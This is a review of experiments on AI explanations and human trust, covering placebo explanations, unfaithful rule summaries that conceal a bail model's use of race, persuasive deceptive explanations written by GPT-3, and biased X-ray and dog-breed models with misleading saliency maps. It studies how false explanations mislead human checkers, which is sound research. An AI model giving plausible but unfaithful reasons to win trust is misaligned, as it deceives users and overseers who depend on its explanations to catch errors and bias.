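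Their mobile app recommended meals. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten read placebos, such as a request to enter age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The remaining ten read that the algorithm would use these details to calculate calorie needs and body mass index, and also saw the system's level of certainty for each recommendation.

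| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed strongly | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues only describe their results because the groups were so small. Still, the difference between two and nine people out of ten is hard to attribute to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value below 0.01. For the salad, the same test gives about 0.09 when comparing the placebo group with the group that saw no explanation. Both values are calculated from the published counts. The finding that attracted attention, that placebos work about as well as real explanations, is the least certain. Twice as many people strongly agreed after reading the real explanations, and groups of ten are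 too small to confirm that difference or rule it out.

The placebo explanations also had some content. At lunch, the app promised that users would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", which offers a benefit even though it gives no real reason. All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, and three who refused it also mentioned the promise. The promise may have influenced people more than the word "since" did.

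The real explanations described an algorithm that did not exist, because the researchers had simulated the recommendations. These explanations were plausible but unfaithful, so the experiment compared empty explanations with fictional ones. The four people in the real-explanation group who chose the salad gave the system's high certainty as their reason, not its account of calories and body mass.

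Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested placebo explanations with chess puzzles, where an explanation can teach something. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers who knew the rules and gave them up to ten practice puzzles about forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece shields a more valuable one behind it. After a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the best one. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew from the recommendation. A third saw the recommendation with advice they could reuse, such as that the move "forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved five test puzzles and rated nine statements on a seven-point scale.

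According to *Quality Without Usefulness*, Shymanski and colleagues found that people were as satisfied with placebos as with useful advice. Shymanski and colleagues go further and conclude that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality. That conclusion also depends on people rating placebos above no explanation. If people given no explanation had been just as satisfied, the placebos would have matched the useful advice without raising satisfaction.

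A small or noisy study could also easily confirm the prediction about placebos and useful advice, because Shymanski and colleagues predicted only that the ratings would not differ significantly, without naming a smallest difference that would matter. The design could hide a difference too. Explanations followed only wrong moves, so a good player saw few of them, and all groups received the same sound recommendations, which alone may have satisfied people.

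They also measured performance on the test puzzles by the number of moves and the time taken. They expected only the useful advice to help, because a learner who has read about a fork can look for another, but can't reuse the statement that a move was the best. They report that the results support their case for useful advice. If so, the satisfaction ratings did not reflect a difference that mattered to the learners.

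*Quality Without Usefulness* compared real explanations with mismatched ones, which it calls placebos. All were written explanations of a model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, but each placebo described a different week. Unlike an empty explanation, a placebo of this kind has content that a reader can check against the figures beside it and so discover the mismatch. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the two language models that had written the explanations, rather than people.

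The two models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 when estimating how far off each forecast was. The average was 3.81 without a written explanation, 3.90 with a mismatched one and 3.95 with the right one. The paper concludes that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The evidence for this is weak, because the increase was significant for the right explanations (p = 0.002) but just missed significance for the mismatched ones (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12). In the fitted model, the right explanation multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 3.0 and the mismatched one by about 2.0. On these estimates, a mismatched explanation had much of the effect of the right one, but some of the effect may still have come from the content. The paper acknowledges that people may not react in the same way as the models.

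Eiband and colleagues recommend that studies of explanations include a placebo group, because a comparison with no explanation mixes the effect of the content with the effect of receiving any reason. This recommendation holds even if their own result does not. In the hotel-review experiment, Lai and Tan's random highlighting served as the placebo, so only the further rise in agreement with real highlighting could count in favour of the method that chose the words.

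### False reasons that people believe

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit a new crime. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use or leave out. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court topped the list of relevant facts. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of those two relevant facts. It was right for 83 per cent of the defendants they tested it on.

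Later, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three summaries of them. Each summary was a short list of if-then rules. Each student then answered, yes or no, whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
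| Summary | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Summary | No | No | 70% |
| Summary | No | Yes | 88% |

All three summaries were accurate by a common technical standard. Lakkaraju and Bastani measure what they call fidelity as the share of cases in which a summary *E* and the model *B* give the same answer:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr\big[E(x) \neq B(x)\big]$$

The three summaries had fidelity scores between 97.3 and 98.9 per cent. Fidelity is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, which concerns the model's reasons as well as its answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a summary can have perfect fidelity and still be entirely unfaithful. Suppose two facts always go together, and the model uses one of them while the summary mentions only the other. The summary will match the model's answer for every defendant, so its fidelity is 100 per cent, but it will give the wrong reason every time. Real data rarely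 contain such perfect pairs, but a postcode, for example, can reveal a good deal about race.

The paper does not give the group sizes, but 41 people in four groups is about ten in each, and 9.1 per cent would be one person in eleven. A change from one person in ten to nine in ten is very unlikely to be chance (Fisher's test gives about 0.001), whereas the difference between 70 and 88 per cent is only one or two people. It is therefore fairly certain that leaving out race and gender raised trust, but uncertain whether mentioning the defendant's record raised it further. The students' comments support this, since most of their reasons concerned whether race and gender appeared. Only 16 of the original 47 students claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, although the paper calls them domain experts.

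These students paid close attention to what the explanations contained. They rejected the model when a summary mentioned race and gender, even if it also mentioned two facts they approved of. Their trust depended on plausibility, which the misleading summaries had and the accurate one lacked. A student who trusted the model after reading a summary without race had no sign that the model used race, so she was not careless. But her trust was unwarranted in the sense of Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, because the summary left out the fault that should have lowered it, and so the fault could not affect her judgement.

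Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the model through several summaries, including ones organised by race or gender. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that offering several summaries is a remedy, but the result fits the idea that a single view of the model was the problem.

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, tested reasons for single predictions made by SAL3, a random classifier, so the reasons did not describe how it made them. They chose cases so that SAL3 was right exactly half the time. The 162 participants believed that they were labelling data to develop it further. Each judged eight cases on two of three subjects: whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water from some source was safe to drink. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in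 it, saw SAL3's prediction, and then kept or changed their answer. One group saw only the prediction. The other also read a reason, for example that 86 per cent of people with a similar age, glucose level and so on were at low risk of a stroke.

In the 473 cases where a participant's first answer differed from SAL3's, the reasons multiplied the odds of switching to SAL3's answer by 2.18 (95 per cent interval 1.04 to 4.56). Someone who would otherwise switch 30 per cent of the time would switch 48 per cent of the time, with an interval of 31 to 66 per cent. The reasons probably had an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

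Stated trust also rose. The odds of giving a higher rating to "I trust the system" were 2.68 times as high with reasons (1.36 to 5.31), and 1.98 times as high for trusting SAL3 to do the rest of the labelling alone (1.05 to 3.72). People who had read reasons were also more confident in their final answers. People who were unsure of their first answer switched far more often than confident people, with or without reasons. Sadeghi and colleagues had expected the reasons to work best on unsure people, but found no significant difference in how much the reasons added.

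The stroke example shows why this result is hard to interpret. SAL3 guessed, so the percentage was not its reason, but Sadeghi and colleagues took the percentage from real records. If most people like this one are at low risk, that is some evidence that this person is too, however SAL3 made its prediction. A participant who switched might therefore have been following the statistics without trusting the system any more than before. The researchers concede that the information was not false, but call it misleading because it was incomplete and unrelated to how SAL3 worked. Their analysis of switching combines SAL3's right and wrong predictions, so it does not show whether the reasons drew people towards wrong answers as strongly as towards right ones.

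The trust ratings also leave out people who answered "don't know", 22 of the 162 on the first question. That may be the most sensible reply about a system whose answers one cannot check. Sadeghi and colleagues compared misleading explanations only with no explanation. Without a placebo group, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the statistics and how much from the presence of an explanation.

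### When people can check the answer

Sadeghi and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting results on explanations and trust with a grid, and they designed their experiment to fill a gap in it. One dimension of the grid is the task's assessability, which is how easily users can tell whether an answer is correct. The other is whether the explanation is genuine, meaning faithful to the system's reasoning. A task can be hard to do but easy to check. Solving a maze takes effort, but anyone can follow a finished path to see whether it reaches the exit. A chess move is harder to check, because most players could not say whether a recommended move is the best one.

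| | Answer easy to check | Answer hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine explanation** | Trust depends mainly on how well the system performs. The explanation has little effect, or lowers trust by exposing errors. | Users cannot judge performance, so the explanation tends to raise trust, sometimes too far. |
| **Misleading explanation** | Performance still matters most, but a persuasive reason may soften the loss of trust after an error. | A persuasive reason may hide errors and raise trust that the system does not deserve. |

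The contrast between the columns makes sense, because people need other signs of whether to trust an answer mainly when they can't see for themselves that it is wrong. Sadeghi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants reported mostly ignoring the AI up to three times as often when judging the sentiment of a text as when answering harder questions from a law-school admission test. But the SAL3 experiment covers only the bottom right cell. The differences between cells come from comparing separate studies, which also differ in their participants, explanations and measures of trust.

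The age experiment shows a weakness in the grid. Sadeghi and colleagues place it in the bottom left cell, which is for misleading explanations of answers that are easy to check. They suggest that people may forgive a system's visible errors if the explanation is persuasive enough. This doesn't fit the experiment well, because people were too bad at guessing ages to tell whether the model's answer was right, and a red blotch on the wall is not a persuasive reason for an age estimate. Viewers could see that the blotch was irrelevant, which let them check the explanation but not the answer.

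Moving the age experiment to the right-hand column does not solve the problem. The grid would then predict that faulty maps raise trust compared with no map, but agreement with the model, if anything, fell. The random highlighting of hotel reviews did raise agreement, perhaps because its irrelevance was harder to see. The bail experiment also fits the grid poorly. The students could not easily check the model's predictions, yet only about one in eleven trusted it after reading a fully genuine account.

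All three results are easier to understand if the grid also includes plausibility. People can trust a model more because of a false reason they find sensible, or stop trusting it because of a true one they find objectionable. "Misleading" covers both a believable statistic about stroke patients and a blotch that highlights nothing in particular, and there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect.

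### Written reasons from language models

Language models can give a fluent and usually plausible reason for almost any answer, right or wrong. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements, read an AI system's verdict, and revise their rating if they wished. About half the verdicts were wrong. Roughly half the participants saw only verdicts, and the rest also saw reasons written by GPT-3. Wrong verdicts increased belief in false headlines more when they came with a reason, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Participants responded to the content of the reasons, giving less credence to those that did not logically support the verdict.

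One example in the paper suggests some caution about its labels. The paper lists the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the experiment used this label, participants who accepted the "deceptive" explanation were correcting a mistake.

More recent studies examine answers that language models produce. Kim and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions. Palod and colleagues used harder questions, from exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight answers each, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for every correct judgement. Participants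 accepted 54.2 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation, 58.0 per cent with an argument for the answer, and 46.9 per cent with arguments for and against it. For right answers, the figures were 60.4, 74.0 and 67.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that explanations raise "false trust", but their evidence for this is weak. Each group of 25 people judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 3.8 points could easily be chance. False trust, which they measure as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was also highest in the group without an explanation, at 47.3 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent in the group shown only an argument for the answer.

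A fourth group saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text it generates before answering. They accepted 54.0 per cent of the wrong answers, almost the same as without an explanation, and 75.0 per cent of the right ones. This does not fit the researchers' statement that traces increase acceptance regardless of correctness. If the result held up in a larger study, it would be a modest success for traces.

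Palod and colleagues also asked participants how familiar they were with each question, which allows a rough test of the grid's two columns within one experiment. Among people who did not know how to solve a question, 54.3 per cent of accepted answers were wrong without an explanation and 53.6 per cent with a one-sided argument. Among people who said they knew the answer at once, the figures were 29.2 and 33.3 per cent. Knowing the subject clearly helped, but the arguments did not appear to do more harm to people who could not check the answer. Some of these percentages are probably based on little more than a dozen judgements, so they are poor evidence against the grid.

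Even a faithful explanation can make a wrong answer look sound. In another experiment from *Quality Without Usefulness*, the researchers altered past electricity consumption figures so that they no longer suited the season, which made the forecasts unreliable. The written explanations accurately reported how the forecasting model had used the altered figures. The two language models acting as judges recognised 30 per cent of the unreliable forecasts without these explanations and only 15 per cent with them. They also accepted 98.3 per cent of the reliable forecasts with explanations, up from 95.0 per cent without. The explanations seem to have made them more inclined to call any forecast reliable.

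Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, with 83.0 per cent of ratings favourable, even though a different model had written them after the answer existed and they had no connection with how it was reached. Only 56.5 per cent of ratings were favourable for the reasoning traces, which came from the model that gave the answer. A trace may not faithfully record what a model did, but it does come from the process that produced the answer.

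## Clinicians and data scientists shown faulty explanations

Most participants so far were members of the public, who knew little about saliency maps beyond what they had learned from a short guide. Doctors and machine-learning engineers might do better, but for different reasons. A doctor knows what would be a sound reason for a diagnosis, such as a shadow on the lung for pneumonia, but may not know what the colours on the map mean, how the software computes them or when they mislead. An engineer may understand how the maps work without being able to judge whether a reason is medically sound.

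### Clinicians and biased models of chest X-rays

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Malcom and Smith describe the study in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants read about real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no help with the first two cases. For three of the next six, they saw ratings from a standard model, and for the other three, they saw ratings from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map on the X-ray.

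One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, and its maps highlighted areas of low bone density. Another attributed heart failure to overweight people, and its maps marked body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). These maps looked wrong because the models were wrong, like the map that correctly marks the rails under a train. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the problem to be obvious, because the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness. They expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

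The clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time when unaided. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians who saw the maps still did much worse than they had unaided, so the maps clearly did not make up the loss. It is uncertain whether they helped a little. They reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done slight harm or prevented more than half of the estimated loss. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because a clinician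 can notice an odd map and still diagnose pneumonia.

The unaided cases always came first, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the change from the baseline. This does not affect the comparison between clinicians with and without maps. That comparison also does not support the worry that any map makes people follow a model more closely. If maps had this effect, clinicians with maps should have done worse on the biased predictions than those without, but the estimate is that they did better.

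The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss without maps came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses that patients did not have, as one would expect if they followed a model that predicts pneumonia in very old patients.

Jabbour's explanation to Malcom and Smith is that clinicians have to understand what the map means. This takes knowledge of the method, as the example of low bone density shows. A viewer who sees colour on a bone has to work out that the bone is thin, that thin bone suggests old age, and that the model was using age as a shortcut. The law students in the bail experiment had an easier task, because the rules they read named race and gender in words. Old age and excess weight are also real risk factors for pneumonia and heart failure, so a clinician who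 did interpret the map correctly might have thought the model's use of them was reasonable.

Clinicians may also pay little attention to maps of any kind. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding the maps, which were not deliberately faulty, was not significant. This is consistent with the surgeons relying mostly on the predictions, although a map that marks the expected place would also give them little reason to change their minds.

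Jabbour and colleagues did not test specialists in reading X-rays, and they acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the explanations better. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gives a hint about how much experience matters by comparing students with qualified radiographers. The radiographers were more accurate both when the AI feedback was correct and when it was incorrect, but the overall difference between the groups was not significant. Some of the radiographers may have qualified recently, which would make the groups more alike. The comparison is of diagnostic accuracy, so it does not show whether experience makes people better at rejecting a bad explanation.

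### Data scientists and rearranged charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who work with models, using charts as explanations instead of heat maps. The models used facts from the 1994 US census, such as age, education and marital status, to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. The charts showed how much each fact contributed. Some participants worked with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each fact, so software can plot the effects directly. Others worked with a more complex model and SHAP, a program that divides the credit for each prediction among the facts.

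The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by replacing the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. Eleven data scientists from a large technology company then explored the data, a model and its charts. Only four questioned the jump, and the participants noticed an average of about 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared. Yet they rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at an average of 5.0 out of 7. One participant could not say why age 38 had such a strong effect, but decided that it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly.

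A survey tested how 197 people with machine-learning experience responded to false explanations. About half saw the true charts. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. The models were the same for both groups.

People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But they were not significantly less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they did not differ significantly in how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds of people rated the model ready.

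The participants doubted the model, with no easy way of knowing that it had not changed and that the explanations were false. Some assumed that the software worked, and someone who assumes this will take a strange chart as information about the model. In the smaller study, one participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

This survey asked about the explanations and the model separately, whereas Chu and colleagues asked a single question about age maps. With about 100 people in each group, the survey would usually have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations (calculated from the group sizes), so a large drop in confidence in the explanations is unlikely, though a small one is possible. The true charts could also look odd, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. One person who saw them objected to marital status being the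 strongest predictor of income.

Few participants understood the method well, despite their experience with machine learning. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately explain the score on the charts for single predictions, and 1.9 per cent could do so for the charts that summarised the whole model. About half did not understand the scores at all. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how people who understand an explanation method would react to a false chart.

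People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. Their reluctance was justified, because the data had faults whichever charts they saw. Experience had a correlation of only −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the model, although Kaur and colleagues describe the relationship as strong. Experience would account for about 3 and 7 per cent of the variation in those ratings. The analysis also combines people who saw true charts with people who saw rearranged ones, so it shows that experienced people were more sceptical in general, not that they were better at telling a false chart from a true one.

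Explanations may discourage professionals from using what they know. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without them, and were 17 per cent less accurate about the data and the model.

### Dog-breed models with planted defects

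In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to check models before sale. They recruited participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent reported experience with machine learning. Each participant saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breed and a saliency map, then rated how ready the model was for customers on a scale from 1 to 5. A short guide introduced participants to the ten breeds.

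One model was normal. The researchers gave participants four defective cases to judge alongside it:

- a model with random weights in its last layer, as in the first step of the model-randomisation test
- a model trained on photographs with random breed labels
- the normal model, applied to breeds it had never learned
- a model trained on photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

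The first three defects produce wrong labels. Participants rejected these models, and most gave the labels as their reason, not the maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using saliency maps, but participants didn't need maps to reject models with these three defects. If a model labels a pug as a Saint Bernard, the label is enough to show that the model is not ready for sale.

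Relying on the labels may also have been the better strategy. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a simulation of the random-label case, with a trained program in place of the human checker. The program was more than 95 per cent accurate when it used the model's predictions, but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate with saliency maps. A program may miss things that a person would see, so this is only modest support. The 2020 experiment is also limited, as its researchers acknowledge, because people who can't judge the answers for themselves might depend less on the labels.

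The model that relied on backgrounds is the most informative case. Participants saw its predictions for dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, so its labels should usually have been right, leaving the saliency map as the main clue to its flaw. These are the average ratings for that model and the normal one.

| Type of map | Normal model | Model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
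| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of an image to make the map less speckled. With SmoothGrad or plain gradients, people rated the defective model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the normal one on a five-point scale. Most participants also said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. This looks like a partial success for the maps. People rejected this model less firmly than the ones with wrong labels, but that is reasonable for a model that gives right answers for a bad reason.

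The integrated-gradients maps gave no such warning. People rated the same normal model about a point lower with these maps than with the other two kinds. The look of a map evidently affected their opinion of the model, despite their technical experience.

Two features of the design make the success harder to interpret. A dog on an artificial background may have looked suspicious by itself, and there was no group without maps to test this. Each participant also judged all the models, so they could learn what a better map looked like, which participants in the age experiment could not.

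### Cues that users do not know to look for

Other accidental cues are less conspicuous than a canyon behind a beagle, and a person checking a model may not think of them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore told only some participants about possible accidental cues. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, again rated dog-breed models from 1 to 5.

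Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw concept scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. A third group saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The table shows median ratings.

| | Normal model, not told | Defective model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, told |
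|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw saliency maps gave the defective model a median rating of 3, the midpoint of the scale, against 4 in the control group, a difference the researchers mark as statistically significant. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. After a warning, the median with saliency maps was still 3, and it fell to 2 only with concept scores. One-point differences need caution, because after the warning, people who saw only predictions rated the defective model a point higher than the normal one, for no obvious reason.

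The experiment tests whether people know which cue to suspect, which even a radiologist who understands saliency maps might not know. It doesn't test knowledge of the task or the method, because the published medians do not separate experienced participants from beginners.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps by computer, using models that estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They trained one model to associate a hospital's tag in the image with children who had not reached puberty. On tagged images, its integrated-gradients maps had a similarity of 0.67 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. When the cue was a blurred background, the similarity was 0.19. Even a map that marked the whole background would not show that blur was the reason.

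A saliency map can also make a sound model look faulty. On tagged images, integrated-gradients maps from a normal model, which did not rely on the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to the ideal map for the tag. Someone who knows about hospital tags and sees one highlighted could therefore reject a model that does not use it.

The choice of images also affects whether someone can spot the defect. On X-rays without a tag, the integrated-gradients maps of the defective and normal models had a similarity of 0.35, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. The maps differed, but someone checking a single model has no second map for comparison, and the maps of two sound models might differ too. To see the map highlight the tag, she has to pick an X-ray that contains one and request the map for the category the tag indicates. She is unlikely to do that on purpose unless she already suspects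 the tag.

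## Studies in which poor explanations lowered trust

In some experiments, people trusted a model less when its explanations looked wrong. The best known is the wolf and husky study, and researchers have since found similar effects with photographs of pets and with offensive tweets. Given these results, the age-guessing and X-ray experiments provide only limited support for a general claim that people accept any explanation.

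### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning looked at ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with maps from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour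 around one image and shows the patches that most influenced the prediction. They then answered the same questions again.

| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues give no significance test, and their totals do not show how many students changed their minds in each direction. The totals do, however, limit the possible results of McNemar's exact test, which uses only the students who changed their answer. The p-value is between about 0.016 and 0.09 for trust, and at most about 0.002 for naming the snow. The students very probably had a better idea of what the classifier was doing after seeing the maps. The fall in trust is a little less certain, mainly because 17 of the 27 students had distrusted the classifier from the start. At least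 seven of the ten who had trusted it no longer did after seeing the maps.

The study had no control group, so the maps may not explain all of the change in the students' answers. Some students could have noticed the snow on a second look at the same ten photographs without any map, as 12 had on their first look, especially since both errors were clues to it. Students may also have suspected that their answers ought to change because a researcher showed them something new and repeated the question.

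Alqaraawi and colleagues add that the scenario was very simple, with two categories and an obvious bias, so the results may have little bearing on networks that recognise many kinds of object. Müller's review of saliency-map studies supports their caution, since null effects were more common than benefits and the maps did not always let people tell whether a model had relied on the intended features.

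Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations of two text classifiers that sorted writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. One had learned accidental cues, such as authors' names, and correctly classified 94.0 per cent of the test documents but only 57.3 per cent of a separate set of web pages. For the other, the researchers had removed many of these cues by hand, and it scored 88.6 per cent on the test documents and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. People on Mechanical Turk, who were not experts in machine learning, compared explanations of the two classifiers side by side and were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages.

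Alqaraawi and colleagues object that this experiment had no group without explanations. That seems a smaller problem here than in the husky study, because someone guessing between the two classifiers would be right half the time, and someone relying on the test scores would choose the wrong one.

### Boxes on cats and dogs

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) included a group without explanations. Sixty students reviewed 40 photographs that a system had supposedly sorted into cats and dogs. In fact, the researchers had chosen the labels, so that either 95 or 70 per cent were right, and had drawn red boxes on the photographs by hand. Strong explanations marked eyes, ears, paws and other telling features, while weak ones mostly marked the background or nondescript patches of fur. Fourteen people had rated the boxes beforehand,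 and the researchers redrew or dropped any that were not rated as intended.

The study had six groups of about ten people, one for each combination of system accuracy (two levels) and explanation (strong, weak or none). After the review, everyone saw 50 new photographs without labels or boxes and predicted whether the system would get each one right. They then estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage.

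People who had seen weak explanations expected the system to do worse. The type of explanation accounted for 28.5 per cent of the variation in how far people's predictions departed from the true accuracy (p < 0.001), a large effect by the usual standards, and for 13.0 per cent in the direct estimates (p < 0.05). The weak group's predictions were significantly more pessimistic than those of both other groups, but for the direct estimates the researchers report a significant difference only between weak explanations and none. Strong explanations did not make people more optimistic than no explanation, and the effect of explanation type did not depend significantly on how accurate the system had been.

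The effect is fairly certain to exist, but its size is uncertain because each group had only about ten people. It is less clear whether the participants made a mistake. Nourani and colleagues say that participants underestimated the system, which is true for the 40 photographs the participants had reviewed. But someone who believes that a system recognises cats by the trees behind them has good reason to expect more errors on new photographs. The same inference counted as a success in the husky study. No model produced the boxes, so there is no fact about how the system would have performed on new photographs.

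The design also made the explanations hard to ignore, because participants in the groups with boxes had to rate how well the highlighted area explained the answer for each photograph. They had judged 40 explanations before they estimated the accuracy. Perceived accuracy is also not quite the same as trust, although the researchers expect one to affect the other.

### Random words and invented reasons

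In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) used real classifiers so they could measure how faithful the explanations were. Participants (286 valid cases) sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive ones, then sorted the same tweets again with a classifier's help. Depending on the group, the classifier was right for 97, 76 or 3 per cent of test tweets. The researchers had trained the worst one on reversed labels. Some participants also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either those that counted most towards the classifier's decision or words drawn at random.

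To check the highlighting, Papenmeier and colleagues cut each tweet down to the four highlighted words and ran the classifier again. It repeated its original answer at least 97 per cent of the time with the decisive words, and 72 to 77 per cent of the time with random ones. Guessing would have matched about half the answers, so the random words carried some information.

The table shows average stated trust over 19 questionnaire items. Higher numbers mean more trust.

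| Accuracy of the classifier | No highlighting | Faithful highlighting | Random highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 per cent | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76 per cent | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 per cent | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust most, but random highlighting also lowered trust in the classifier with middle accuracy by 0.4 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. The difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People also rated their understanding of this classifier lower, at an average of 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.7 without highlighting. This is good evidence that an uninformative explanation can reduce stated trust.

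Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people were more alert to the middle classifier because it made more errors, but the averages suggest another possibility. Compared with no highlighting, random highlighting lowered trust by similar amounts, 0.3 points for the best classifier and 0.4 for the middle one. The two classifiers differed more with faithful highlighting, which lowered trust in the best one by 0.3 points but did not lower it in the middle one. The researchers had used different methods to find the decisive words for these two classifiers, so the words highlighted for the middle one may have made more sense to readers.

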